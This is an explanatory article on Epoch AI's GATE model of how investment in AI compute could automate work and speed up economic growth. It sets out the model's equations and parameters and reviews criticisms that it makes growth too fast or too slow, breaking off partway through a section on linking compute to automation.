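# Limitations and criticisms of GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation

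## How GATE works and what it predicts

GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) is a computer model of how spending on artificial intelligence could automate human work and speed up world economic growth. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, released it on 21 March 2025, along with a technical paper and a website where anyone can run it. Economists call this kind of model an integrated assessment model. The term comes from climate economics, where such models combine climate physics with people's decisions about production, consumption and investment. GATE models the engineering of AI instead of the climate.

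GATE's makers wanted to bridge a gap between economists and people who work on AI. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise US output by less than 2% over ten years, with people who find explosive growth plausible. Explosive growth means that gross world product (the total value of everything the world produces in a year) rises by more than 30% a year. GATE has not settled the disagreement. On its default settings, the world economy is growing by 23% a year in 2027. Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on the model, think this extremely unlikely and call the early surge "far too aggressive to be plausible". Some critics conclude that GATE makes growth too fast, while others think it makes growth too slow because it leaves out ways in which AI could speed up research.

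In the model's documentation, Epoch AI credits Ege Erdil with starting the project and building the prototype, and Tamay Besiroglu with coordinating it. Andrei Potlogea, an economist at the University of Edinburgh, refined the economics, Anson Ho helped choose the default values, and Jaime Sevilla and Matthew Barnett also contributed. On the website, users can change the assumptions about AI (such as how much computing it needs before it can do every job), research (how quickly chips and algorithms improve) and the wider economy (how much households discount the future), and see the graphs update. Three optional add-ons add friction to the simulated economy.

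### From a dollar to a digital worker

In GATE, money that the world spends on AI instead of on consumption or ordinary machinery can go to chips, research on better chips, or research on better algorithms.

A dollar spent on chips buys about 10^18 computing operations (FLOP) a year at the default 2025 price. Each extra chip costs more the faster the world tries to expand its stock, because factories and their specialised equipment take years to build. GATE makes this increase much steeper for chips than for other capital. It also assumes that 30% of the chip stock wears out each year, and it caps the total amount of computing because computers give off heat and the planet can shed only so much of it.

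In GATE, spending on research has diminishing returns. With the default settings, doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only about a tenth, because researchers get in each other's way. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and progress slows to nothing as chips or algorithms approach the limits the user has set. Better algorithms improve the performance of every chip already in use, while better chip designs help only those who buy new chips.

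GATE calculates effective compute by multiplying the operations that all these chips perform by a factor for how efficient algorithms have become since 2025. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms therefore raises effective compute as much as doubling the number of chips.

Effective compute then goes to either training, which creates an AI model, or inference, which runs it. Like research, training only has to be done once, and the result can be copied without limit, whereas inference uses compute every time the model runs. GATE assumes that all training feeds one continuous run that never ends. Epoch AI admits this is false, but it is probably harmless, because training budgets have grown so quickly that the latest additions are much larger than everything before them.

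The size of the training run determines the automated share, f, which is the fraction of all labour tasks that AI can perform. GATE ranks these tasks from the easiest for AI to the hardest but doesn't specify where real jobs fall in the ranking. f stays constant until training reaches a certain size. Each tenfold increase after that adds the same number of percentage points to f, until AI can perform every task at the full-automation threshold, T. Using more compute at inference lets a model do tasks somewhat beyond its training, much as a weaker chess program can play better when given more time per move. By default, a model can do a task that calls for ten times as much training as it has had by using a hundred times the inference compute. This substitution has a limit, and tasks beyond it require more training.

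Inference also determines how much work the AI does. GATE measures this in digital workers, the number of human workers whose output on a task would equal the AI's. That number is the compute assigned to the task divided by the compute needed to match one person. Research lowers the cost of running a digital worker. With 2025 chips and algorithms, and ignoring the extra cost of expanding quickly, a dollar's worth of chips could run a thousand digital workers on the easiest task, while a single digital worker on the hardest task would need a million dollars' worth, even after training had advanced far enough for AI to do the task cheaply.

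### From workers to output

Digital workers join human ones, and the two together work with capital and natural resources to produce the world's output. A warning about notation: in Epoch AI's own documents the letter T stands both for this combined labour and for the full-automation threshold. Here T is only the threshold, and combined labour is E. The production function is then

Y = A · E^(1−α−μ) · K^α · F^μ

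Y is gross world product. A is total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain, which economists usually credit to better technology and organisation. K is the stock of capital other than computing hardware. F is any input in fixed supply, such as land. The exponents α and μ set how strongly output responds to K and F. By default α is 0.35 and μ is zero, so F has no effect. Doubling combined labour alone then raises output by 57%, while doubling both combined labour and capital doubles output.

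Combined labour comes from adding up the tasks in a particular way:

E = ( ∫ E(i)^ρ di )^(1/ρ)

The integral runs over every task i from 0, the easiest for AI, to 1, the hardest. E(i) is the labour going into task i. For tasks that AI can perform (i ≤ f), E(i) = L(i) + N(i), where L(i) is the number of human workers and N(i) is the number of digital workers. For the rest, E(i) = L(i). The substitution parameter ρ is always negative in GATE, so plentiful labour on some tasks cannot fully make up for scarce labour on others. Much of the disagreement with economists is about how strong this bottleneck is. In the default version, people whose tasks AI has taken over move immediately and at no cost to tasks it cannot yet do.

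In ordinary growth theory, a country cannot get richer forever just by adding machines, because each new machine has fewer workers to go with it. GATE's human workforce grows by 0.25% a year, but its digital workers multiply as fast as effective compute. Once AI can do every task, investment can expand labour as well as capital, so growth can explode until physical limits on computing begin to constrain it. According to Potlogea and Ho, the main lesson of the whole literature on explosive growth is that investment can increase AI labour far more readily than human labour. This is also almost the only source of faster growth in GATE, which holds A constant.

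Part of the extra output goes back into chips and research, and the loop starts again.

### The planner who knows the ending

There are no AI companies in GATE, and no wages, prices or interest rates. A social planner, an imagined single decision-maker, divides each year's output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips and the two kinds of research, and divides compute between training and inference. The planner's aim is to make the following sum over all future time as large as possible:

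∫ e^(−(β−g)t) · (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1−η) dt

Here c is consumption per person at time t, g is population growth, and β is the rate at which the planner discounts future benefits, 5% a year by default. The parameter η sets how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. At the default of 1.45, an extra dollar is worth about 28 times less to someone who consumes ten times as much. The planner invests heavily in AI even though this should discourage taking consumption from people today to benefit far richer people in the future.

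One reason is that, by default, the planner knows the future path of automation with certainty, including that AI will eventually be able to do every task. This assumption was chosen to make the model easier to solve, not for its realism. With one decision-maker and a known future, the simulation becomes a single optimisation problem that a computer can tackle by gradient descent. It starts from a guess at decades of decisions, alters them slightly in whichever direction increases the sum, and repeats. The problem would be much harder if rival firms had to guess each other's plans or if the path of automation were unknown. One add-on does let the planner be uncertain about how far automation can go.

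The method also explains why the simulated 2025 differs so much from the real one. GATE starts from rough estimates of today's economy and computing stock, but Epoch AI points out that from the first year, the planner invests the optimal amount rather than the amount people actually invest.

### The headline results

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that launched the model, estimates that investment in computing could exceed 10% of gross world product, about fifty times the level at the time. The model's planner diverts much of this money from ordinary capital and spends it well before AI produces much of value. Even with modest returns to research, the world in the simulation accumulates enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. Because GATE assumes that enough compute will automate any task, the simulation bears only on how quickly that compute accumulates.

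In GATE's simulations, the world economy grows 2 to 20 times as fast as its recent average of about 3% a year while automation is under way. It would double in twelve years at the low end of that range, 6% a year, and in a year and a half at the high end, 60%. Growth accelerates over roughly a decade, most sharply when automation is far advanced.

Three months later, Potlogea and Ho reported how growth varies with the share of tasks automated, which is about 10% when the simulation begins. On the default settings, growth may exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth passes 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth, once AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho had expected explosive growth, given how the model works, but were surprised that growth accelerated sharply so long before full automation.

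GATE's developers also came to think that the world may be investing far too little in AI. The world's workers earn roughly $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that. With so much to gain, spending vast sums just to reach full automation sooner can be worthwhile. But this argument holds only if the gains are real and investors are certain of them, and GATE assumes by default that its planner is certain.

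### How the authors want the results read

GATE's results describe what would happen if the model's equations and the user's settings were right, and if AI improved only through more computing and better algorithms. Epoch AI states in the documentation that they are not its forecasts. It recommends GATE for qualitative patterns and calls the quantitative predictions "substantially more uncertain and unreliable". The model is especially weak near and after full automation. Training then drops to zero because the model includes only tasks that humans can do, which leaves nothing to train for. The optimiser can also fail, so Epoch AI advises anyone who gets a strange result on the website to change the settings slightly and see whether the result jumps.

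This is sensible advice, but qualitative patterns are hard to separate from specific numbers. "Growth accelerates well before full automation" is a qualitative claim, but it would interest few people if "well before" meant when 95% of tasks were automated instead of 30%. Potlogea and Ho also want to change readers' minds. They argue that the simulations make it hard to justify high confidence that explosive growth is impossible, and they are equally doubtful of people who treat it as nearly certain. So they are offering GATE as loose evidence, and critics can fairly test it that way.

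At the launch, Epoch AI promised a further technical paper on the model's predictions "in the near future" and planned to address the more important limitations. Potlogea and Ho's newsletter article covers some of this, but neither the paper nor a revised model seems to have appeared by December 2026, so the dispute is still about the first version. Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) leaves the calibration of GATE against real-world data to "further work", and its plans for the year ahead do not include a new release. According to the documentation at the end of November 2026, Epoch AI was still only planning an analysis of which settings matter most. Other researchers still cite the original paper, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) did in October. Departures may partly explain the delay. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduced Erdil and Besiroglu in an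 interview as former leaders of Epoch AI who were launching Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and Epoch AI now lists Barnett as a former employee too.

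## The objection that GATE makes growth too fast

GATE's developers do not believe its figure of 23% growth in 2027, so their dispute with economists is over what produced the figure and how much of the model it discredits. Economists mainly object that in GATE, AI starts doing a task almost as soon as it is able to. In reality, a firm has to buy the system and reorganise around it, a regulator may have to approve it, and someone may have to build a robot. Displaced workers also have to find other work.

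### Being able to do a job and doing it

Potlogea and Ho point out in a note that the automated share measures what AI can do, not how much of the work it does. In GATE, once AI can do a task, its use is limited only by the amount of compute available to run it.

In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of Empiricrafting's podcast *Justified Posteriors*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at roughly one in a thousand, and reading the paper barely changed their estimate. Growth that fast can't come from software alone, because people who mine ore by hand or clean houses would also have to produce far more. Benzell tried to construct a scenario for it, supposing that AI able to do any non-physical job arrived tomorrow and that such jobs make up a quarter of all work. AI would have to take over practically all of them by 2027,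 since there would be no time to build machines for the physical jobs.

Fradkin expects a longer delay even where the technology works. Firms that adopt a major new technology often spend years reorganising around it, and this effort hardly shows up in measured output until perhaps five or ten years later.

Regulation would cause some of the delay. Epoch AI says it could shield some occupations, such as lawyers and judges, from automation, and hopes to include such rules in a future release. Benzell wanted the current release to have a setting for them, so that users could see how occupational licensing or mandatory safety checks would affect the pace of growth.

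A bigger gap is that GATE has no robots, even though its tasks include mining and cleaning as well as desk work. Epoch AI concedes that AI has progressed more slowly in the physical world and that digital workers doing physical tasks may need quite different inputs, but it found no good measurements for modeling this. Benzell thinks full automation would require replacing most of the world's existing machinery, and Fradkin compares this to the switch to electric cars, which are still far from replacing the whole fleet.

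GATE's default assumption about workers leaves out retraining, job search and moving house, although Epoch AI cites research on trade shocks that finds substantial obstacles to all three. GATE also has a single planner, whereas the real world has rival companies. A company with market power might hold a capability back or charge a high price for it, and Potlogea and Ho accept that leaving this out may overstate how fast digital workers multiply. Competition could also waste resources, because labs in a race would train similar models separately, while GATE has a single training run. Benzell would divide the training figures by five to allow for this, but adds that it might mean a delay of only a year, given how fast compute grows.

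### One number for every pair of tasks

GATE uses a single fixed substitution parameter, ρ, for every pair of tasks. Benzell finds this absurd, since it requires a view on how well trimming a hedge substitutes for driving a bus. Most pairs of tasks may be fairly easy to substitute, but the minority that are not limit growth, so Benzell advises users to set ρ to make bottlenecks strong.

In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub worries more about how AI's effect on workers changes over time. An AI that does routine work makes an experienced professional more valuable, but a better AI might supervise or replace that professional. AI can therefore go from complementing a person to competing with them within the period that GATE simulates, and a fixed ρ cannot represent that change. Epoch AI trusts the model's qualitative predictions most, but Golub suspects that many of them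 would be fragile if ρ could vary.

Golub also asks what happens if automation creates new work for people, such as taking part in trials of drugs that AI has designed. GATE has a fixed list of tasks, so each one that AI learns brings full automation closer. If new human tasks kept appearing, full automation would take longer to reach, and Benzell can imagine them appearing faster than AI learns the old ones. Epoch AI acknowledges that GATE leaves out new tasks, and Golub wanted a fuller discussion of how this affects the results.

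GATE's use of a planner leaves out several things that policymakers care about. Governments can tax or subsidise investment in AI, and they can subsidise the productivity of human workers. Golub thinks such policies would be easy to add and expects they could shift the timeline a lot. AI research can also do harm that no company pays for, including loss of control over weapons, biological hazards and political instability, in which case slower development might be better for society. Not all of these omissions imply slower growth, however. Where the winner takes most of the market, firms may spend too much on research in the hope of monopoly profits. While GATE was in progress, Benzell asked Besiroglu to let users set the saving rate themselves. If income moves from workers to the owners of capital, investment depends on how much those owners save and on whether governments run large deficits.

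Golub still calls GATE "an impressive achievement", recommends publication and treats nearly all of these points as next steps. Benzell and Fradkin also thought GATE helps economists and technologists talk to each other, though Benzell would not use it for prediction.

### How tightly a bottleneck binds

In GATE's formula for combined labour, E, the effect of automation depends on ρ and on whether displaced workers can move to other tasks. Suppose that workers are spread evenly over all tasks, AI can do none of them, and E equals 1. AI then becomes able to do 30% of tasks, with unlimited digital workers on each. Because ρ is negative, a task with unlimited labour adds nothing to the integral in the formula, so only the other 70% of tasks count. If the displaced workers don't move, E rises to 0.7^(1/ρ). If they spread evenly over the remaining tasks, each of those tasks has 1/0.7, or about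 1.43, times as many people as before, which multiplies E by a further 1.43.

| ρ | Displaced workers | Combined labour multiplies by at most | Yearly growth if this takes 5 years | Yearly growth if this takes 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.65 (default) | move | 2.47 | 20% | 1.8% |
| −0.65 (default) | stay put | 1.73 | 12% | 1.1% |
| −5 | move | 1.53 | 9% | 0.9% |
| −5 | stay put | 1.07 | 1.4% | 0.1% |

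If workers can't move between tasks, unlimited AI on almost a third of all tasks adds just 7% to combined labour under the strongest bottleneck GATE allows. But if workers can move, the gain is 43% even with an infinitely strong bottleneck, because they all switch to the remaining tasks.

These are ceilings on the size of the gain. Growth also depends on how quickly the gain arrives, and here a bottleneck has less power. If AI is unlimited on the tasks it can do and workers move, then, leaving out population growth,

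growth of E = (1 − 1/ρ) × (yearly rise in f) / (1 − f)

The first factor is 2.54 at the default ρ and 1.2 with a strong bottleneck (ρ = −5). Suppose the automated share, f, rises by five percentage points a year. When f is 30%, combined labour grows by 18% a year at the default and 9% with the strong bottleneck. When f is 80%, it grows by 63% and 30%. Growth speeds up in both cases because each further five points is a larger share of the tasks left for humans. A strong bottleneck therefore doesn't prevent an acceleration if AI keeps taking over tasks at a steady pace and people can switch to the remaining ones. Anything that slows the pace cuts growth in proportion, so the points about slow adoption, regulation and robots are the more damaging part of the economists' case.

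Potlogea and Ho say that much stronger bottlenecks typically fail to stop the acceleration in GATE. The formula gives this claim some support, but the calculation they cite does not. In that calculation, an example from the technical paper, unlimited labour on a third of tasks multiplies output by 2.25. This is a one-off gain, so it doesn't show how fast output grows, and the example sets ρ to −0.5, which makes the bottleneck weaker than the default.

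### Weak links

Many growth economists predict much slower growth than GATE does because they give more weight to bottlenecks. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the most detailed recent work of this kind, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford measure how machines took over tasks in the United States and project the process forward. They mention GATE only in a list of earlier work on explosive growth and do not critique it. Epoch AI thanks Jones and fellow economists Tyler Cowen and Anton Korinek for feedback on the model, but does not report what they thought of it.

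In Jones and Tonetti's model, as in GATE, machines gradually take over a range of tasks that complement one another. The strength of the resulting bottleneck depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. GATE's default σ is about 0.61, while Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, or a ρ of about −2.3. They calculate that infinite productivity at every cognitive task, which they take to be a third of the economy, would raise GDP by only 18%. Infinite productivity at software alone would add less than 1%. With GATE's default σ, their formula gives 87% for cognitive tasks instead of 18%. Both figures are somewhat low because the calculation holds everything else fixed and assumes that the people who used to do cognitive work produce nothing elsewhere.

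Some evidence supports the lower σ. Chips now hold 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% in the dot-com era to 3.0%. We would expect this if extra computing is of limited use without more of everything else. GATE takes its ρ from estimates of how easily capital substitutes for labour. Jones and Tonetti argue that such estimates are too high for this purpose because they include the effect of firms moving tasks from people to machines. GATE also uses these estimates inconsistently. The estimated elasticity between capital and labour is below one, but GATE's production function fixes that elasticity at one and applies the estimates to substitution between tasks.

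If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, Jones and Tonetti expect US growth of only 2.5% by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. These numbers come from a preliminary draft of March 2026 and are not final. In a July 2026 blog post, *weak links and limits to economic growth*, Bayesian Investor quotes 13% for 2040 but expects at least 30%.

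The gap between these projections and GATE's has more to do with the speed of automation than with σ. Jones and Tonetti estimate that since 1950 machines have taken over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks in American business each year, which is the same quantity as the fraction in the formula above. If AI raises GATE's automated share from 10% to 50% in ten years, that fraction averages 6%, and combined labour grows by up to 15% a year at GATE's default σ. Switching to Jones and Tonetti's σ lowers that growth to 8%, provided that workers can move, whereas keeping GATE's σ and slowing automation to the historical pace lowers it to about 4%.

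The historical pace is itself uncertain. Jones and Tonetti estimated it by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each decade, a measurement they call "heroic". They estimate that machines have improved faster than people by at least 3.6 percentage points a year, but that minimum would drop to 0.1 if the true pace of automation were half of ChatGPT's answer. It is also unclear why AI should keep to the historical pace. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that their model contains little specific to AI. It has no digital workers whose numbers grow with investment in AI, which is the main source of growth in GATE. Its inventors also can't concentrate on the tasks that limit output, although the profits from doing so would encourage them to.

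Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, whereas in GATE it can accelerate once 30% of tasks are automated.

Acemoglu's estimate is lower still. According to Jones and Tonetti, he estimates that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the next decade. His estimate dates from 2024 and, like Jones and Tonetti's paper, is not a response to GATE. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and got 0.7 percentage points, so even economists who don't expect explosive growth can differ by a factor of seven. These estimates can't be compared directly with GATE's results because GATE holds total factor productivity constant.

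### The reply from GATE's developers

Potlogea and Ho respond to the objection that growth is too fast by turning on GATE's three add-ons together. They set the research wedge, which cuts the return on research, to 10. They assume that the planner assigns a 50% probability to automation stopping at 30% of tasks, and that workers never change tasks. Growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as in the fastest-growing East Asian economies of the twentieth century, and it becomes explosive near full automation.

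This result deserves some weight, because a world in which nobody ever changes task is harsher than the real one. But the uncertainty is milder than it sounds, because the add-on changes only what the planner believes, and automation still continues to 100%. Once AI can do more than 30% of tasks, the planner sees that the pessimistic belief was wrong and becomes certain of full automation. When growth reaches 12%, at 40% of tasks, the earlier uncertainty affects it only through the investment that the planner held back.

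Epoch AI's paper and the example on its website also differ on how the planner updates its beliefs. Suppose the planner starts with a 50% belief that automation will stop at half of all tasks, 30% that it will stop at 80%, and 20% that it will reach every task. Once AI passes the halfway mark, the paper's rule keeps the remaining odds at 30 to 20, so the probabilities become 60% and 40%. The website's example divides the discarded 50% equally and arrives at 55% and 45%, which makes the planner too optimistic about full automation. This doesn't affect Potlogea and Ho's result, which has only two possibilities, so ruling one out leaves 100% on the other under either rule.

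A more serious weakness is that none of the add-ons represents slow adoption. The research wedge lowers research spending, uncertainty lowers investment, and the ban on changing tasks tightens the bottleneck, but none of them makes firms wait before using AI that works or requires anyone to build robots. Users can cap the automated share at, for example, 80%, which is the closest GATE comes to the no-takeoff setting that Benzell asked for. A cap limits how far automation goes but doesn't delay it, and Epoch AI reports that a high cap changes results little until automation reaches it.

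Two of GATE's developers had defended this kind of result before the model existed. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argued that even if regulation or a preference for human-made goods kept large parts of the economy from being automated, the gains from automating the rest would be massive. The size of those gains depends on how tightly the remaining human tasks limit output. If 5% of tasks stay human and displaced workers don't move into them, unlimited AI on the other tasks multiplies combined labour by about 100 at GATE's default ρ, but by only 3.6 at Jones and Tonetti's value. Spread over thirty years, a factor of 3.6 is about 4% growth a year. If all workers could move to the remaining tasks, both multiples would be twenty times larger, so the argument is much stronger if displaced workers can retrain.

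Another reason Potlogea and Ho give for not adding more frictions is that the more bottlenecks they introduce to moderate the model's results, the more they risk forcing it to produce the answer they want. That is a fair worry about adding frictions until growth looks sensible, but it is less persuasive against a friction whose size comes from outside evidence. GATE already has one such friction, which limits how fast the world can expand its stock of chips. Epoch AI set it using a study of 635 chip factories, which typically took around two years to go from construction to production. Epoch AI could similarly estimate a delay in adoption from the history of earlier technologies. Leaving this delay out sets it to zero, which also pushes the model towards a particular answer. Including it would probably remove the surge in 2027. It would do less to prevent explosive growth later, because even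 slow automation produces very fast growth when few human tasks are left, unless some of them are never automated.

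## The objection that GATE makes growth too slow

Although GATE omits delays that would slow growth, it also omits sources of faster growth, the biggest being technological progress outside AI. The model holds total factor productivity, A, constant, so digital workers can do a chemist's job, but their research never leads to better drugs or batteries. GATE doesn't even include the ordinary progress of recent decades, so without AI, its growth rate would eventually settle at 0.25% a year, the rate at which the workforce grows. Epoch AI acknowledges that the omission may make its estimates "excessively conservative".

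Epoch AI kept A constant because letting it respond to AI can make growth accelerate without limit. This can happen if a bigger economy does more research, research raises A, and a higher A makes the economy bigger still. For example, if output takes ten years to double and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, output becomes infinite after twenty years. GATE's optimiser typically compares plans over 160 years, and it would have no usable numbers for most of those years. The obstacle is mostly computational, because the planner's sum could still be finite: at the default η, the benefit from consumption has an upper limit. Epoch AI expects a solvable version to need limits on energy, heat and raw materials, and left this for later.

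### Growth after full automation

With A constant, almost all growth must come from accumulating machines and digital workers, and the rate of this kind of growth tends to level off. Suppose AI can do every task, and a dollar's worth of machines and digital workers produces a dollar of output a year. If the world invests 40% of its output in them and 10% of the stock wears out each year, the economy grows by 30% in the first year. It then has 30% more machines, digital workers and output, so it grows by 30% again the next year.

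In GATE, growth can accelerate while automation is under way, because AI keeps taking over tasks and digital workers keep getting cheaper. It stops accelerating once no tasks are left to automate and chips and algorithms reach their limits. GATE holds total factor productivity (A) fixed. If A could rise, each dollar's worth of machines would produce more every year, and growth would go on accelerating. Epoch AI wants future work to test whether growth would still level off if AI could speed up research in general.

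GATE's predictions are weakest near full automation and afterwards, when AI training stops in the model. Epoch AI accepts that in reality AI might then learn valuable tasks that no human can do, so more training could still be worthwhile. People who expect the most dramatic effects from AI are mostly thinking of this period, so this is also where they disagree with GATE most.

### Greenblatt's review

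Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a broader objection in a review available as Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*. Greenblatt thought GATE was better than earlier models at representing how money is earned from AI and invested in chip factories. But Greenblatt called some of its assumptions "fatal", because they amount to ignoring AI that is faster or better than people. Greenblatt spent about three hours on the review, skipped or skimmed parts of the paper, and often could not tell whether GATE covered a point.

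Some of the criticism is mistaken. Greenblatt could not see how the returns to software research fall as algorithms approach their limits, but the paper has a formula for this. GATE also accounts for speed to some extent, by counting an AI that works ten times as fast as a person as ten digital workers. In research, though, one very fast worker avoids the problem of ten ordinary workers getting in each other's way. GATE cannot represent this difference because its research equations include only money, not workers. They also cannot represent an AI with better ideas than any human.

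Greenblatt asked whether AI could help build chip factories faster, and in GATE it can't. By default, doubling the world's stock of chips in one year costs ten times the basic price of the added chips. This multiple is the same after full automation as in 2025, no matter how many digital workers could help build the factories.

GATE also divides all compute between training and inference and leaves none for experiments. Greenblatt believes that research currently uses more compute than training or useful inference does. Leaving out experiments could make growth too fast, because GATE puts some compute toward automation that companies actually use for experiments. But it could also make growth too slow, because having more chips doesn't help research in GATE.

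Greenblatt tried the website's 95th-percentile scenario, and the results were much less aggressive than Greenblatt's median expectation. Greenblatt suspected that no settings would close the gap but wasn't sure, partly because the website was slow and one simulation never finished.

### The software equation

The equation for software research explains much of this gap:

growth of S = θ · R^λ · S^(−φ) · (1 − log S / log S_max)

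S is the efficiency of algorithms compared with 2025, and R is yearly spending on software research. The constant θ makes progress start at 70% a year on a budget of $5 billion. The exponent λ, 0.14, sets how much extra spending helps, and φ, 0.32, sets how much harder progress becomes as algorithms improve. The last factor shrinks to zero as S approaches its ceiling, S_max. The default ceiling is 10,000 in the documentation and in one of the paper's tables, but 100,000 in the paper's text. Epoch AI calls the ceiling "highly speculative" and considers values from 100 to 10^12 in the documentation.

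The ratio λ/φ measures the returns to research. If spending grows by 1% a year for a long time, efficiency grows by λ/φ percent a year, as long as it is far below its ceiling. With the paper's exponents, the ratio is 0.14/0.32, or about 0.44. But Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, whom the paper cites, estimate it at around 1.25 across software fields such as computer vision and chess.

The difference comes from an adjustment for prices. The cited estimates measure research input as labour, and the one Epoch AI relies on most, for the chess program Stockfish, gives a λ of 0.4. Dividing that by the ratio of 1.25 gives the φ of 0.32. GATE measures research input in dollars, and because researchers are scarce, their pay goes up when a company spends more on research. Epoch AI assumes that doubling the budget buys only 27% more labour, and so multiplies λ by 0.35 to get 0.14. It leaves φ unchanged, which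 lowers the ratio from 1.25 to 0.44. But Epoch AI's two descriptions of the default settings contradict each other, because the documentation lists a ratio of 1.25 with a λ of 0.14, which would make φ about 0.11.

Whether the ratio is above or below 1 matters most once AI does the research. Better algorithms then let the same chips run more AI researchers, so research effort rises in proportion to S, and the growth of S is proportional to S^(λ−φ) until the ceiling begins to matter. Each improvement makes the next one come faster if the ratio is above 1, and more slowly if it is below 1. With a λ of 0.4, making algorithms ten times as efficient speeds up progress by 20%, while with a λ of 0.14 it slows progress by 34%.

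The adjustment is reasonable for human researchers but harder to defend for AI researchers, which a company can copy. The chips they run on may still become scarce, however. Epoch AI suggests choosing λ to suit either human or automated research, but λ can't rise during a simulation as AI takes over the research.

The default ceiling would prevent an acceleration even without the price adjustment. The last column of this table shows the case where AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips and λ is 0.4.

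| Efficiency of algorithms (2025 = 1) | Yearly progress on $5 billion | Yearly progress on $5 trillion | Yearly progress with AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 184% | 70% |
| 10 | 25% | 66% | 63% |
| 100 | 8% | 21% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 5% | 30% |

AI researchers make progress far faster in the later stages, but it still slows down from the start. The first tenfold gain in efficiency speeds up research by 20%, while the approaching ceiling cuts progress by 25%. If the ceiling were 10^12, progress would accelerate until algorithms were nearly four million times as efficient as in 2025. Whether AI research can keep accelerating by itself therefore depends on the height of the ceiling, which Epoch AI admits it can barely estimate.

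Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that GATE cannot produce a software intelligence explosion as people usually describe it, in which AI systems repeatedly improve their own algorithms without needing many more chips or a booming economy. Efficiency in GATE could in principle rise by several orders of magnitude in a year, but only if the whole economy grew at absurd rates, such as 1,000% a year. Under the model's equation, a tenfold gain within one year, starting in 2025, would require a research budget of about eleven times gross world product, and a hundredfold gain would require about 200,000 times.

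### Broad automation or automated research

Two of GATE's developers, Erdil and Barnett, think an intelligence explosion is the wrong thing to focus on. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they estimate that research spending produced only about a fifth of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988, while capital investment produced about half. The US also spends roughly twenty times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so automating ordinary jobs would create far more value than automating research.

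They also doubt that AI would automate research first. They judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for only six of the fourteen tasks that make up a medical scientist's job. The rest require work such as handling samples or directing studies, and an AI that could do all of those tasks could already do most other jobs.

AI research itself might be an exception, since it involves little laboratory work. Erdil and Barnett reply that it needs both researchers and compute for experiments. If researchers were the only input, they would consider a self-sustaining software boom about as likely as not. In US manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. If it were the same between researchers and compute, and both mattered equally, unlimited AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would raise research input only fivefold. Erdil and Barnett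 admit that nobody has a good estimate for AI research, so using the manufacturing figure is a guess, though a sensible one.

The developers' argument supports GATE's focus on labour but not its constant A. They accept that fully automating research would by itself add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. They also expect a much larger economy to become more productive in other ways, such as by learning from experience. GATE includes neither effect outside AI, so by its developers' own reasoning it omits a source of growth.

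Erdil has since become less dismissive of an intelligence explosion. In the 2025 interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Besiroglu did not find one plausible and expected human-level AI in 2045 or later. Erdil also told Epoch AI that some earlier predictions about AI's progress in mathematics and the revenue of leading labs had been too conservative. By November 2026, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. That is a substantial chance for something GATE rules out. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

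### Do the errors cancel?

Potlogea and Ho point out that GATE is criticized both for making growth too fast and for making it too slow, and they treat this as a reason for moderate confidence about whether explosive growth will be possible by the end of the century. They think anyone who puts the probability below 1% or above 99% is probably overconfident.

GATE's opposite errors need not cancel. They may differ in size, and they matter at different times, so GATE's growth could easily be much too fast in 2027 and too slow in 2050. Slow adoption matters most early on. Accounting for it would remove the surge of 2027, and automated research would add back only a few percentage points, even if AI could fully automate research by then. Decades later, firms may have caught up with what AI can do, while the scientific and technological progress missing from GATE keeps compounding.

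The errors also affect each other. If AI speeds up research on robots, it shortens one of the delays that economists worry about. If regulation keeps AI out of much of the economy, less money is available for research. Correcting both errors could therefore make the model's projected growth much faster or much slower.

Having critics on both sides doesn't show that a model is near the truth either. If GATE predicted 10% growth in 2027, most economists would still find it too fast, and people who expect an intelligence explosion would still find it too slow. Large errors of unknown size are a good reason for wide uncertainty, and that is enough for Potlogea and Ho to reject 1% and 99%. But such errors give no reason to think that the right answer is close to GATE's.

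## Whether GATE's inputs can support its numbers

GATE assumes that enough effective compute will automate every task. Critics question how the model links compute to automation. Some economists expect certain tasks to always need people, while Greenblatt expects AI to advance much faster than even GATE's 95th-percentile scenario allows.

### From compute to automation

While automation is spreading, GATE calculates the automated share, f, as

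f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₀) / (log T − log C₀)

Here f₀ is the share of tasks that AI can do at the start, 10% by default. C is the effective compute that has gone into training, increased to allow for extra inference. C₀ is the value of C at which automation starts to spread. Below C₀, f stays at f₀, and above T it is 100%.

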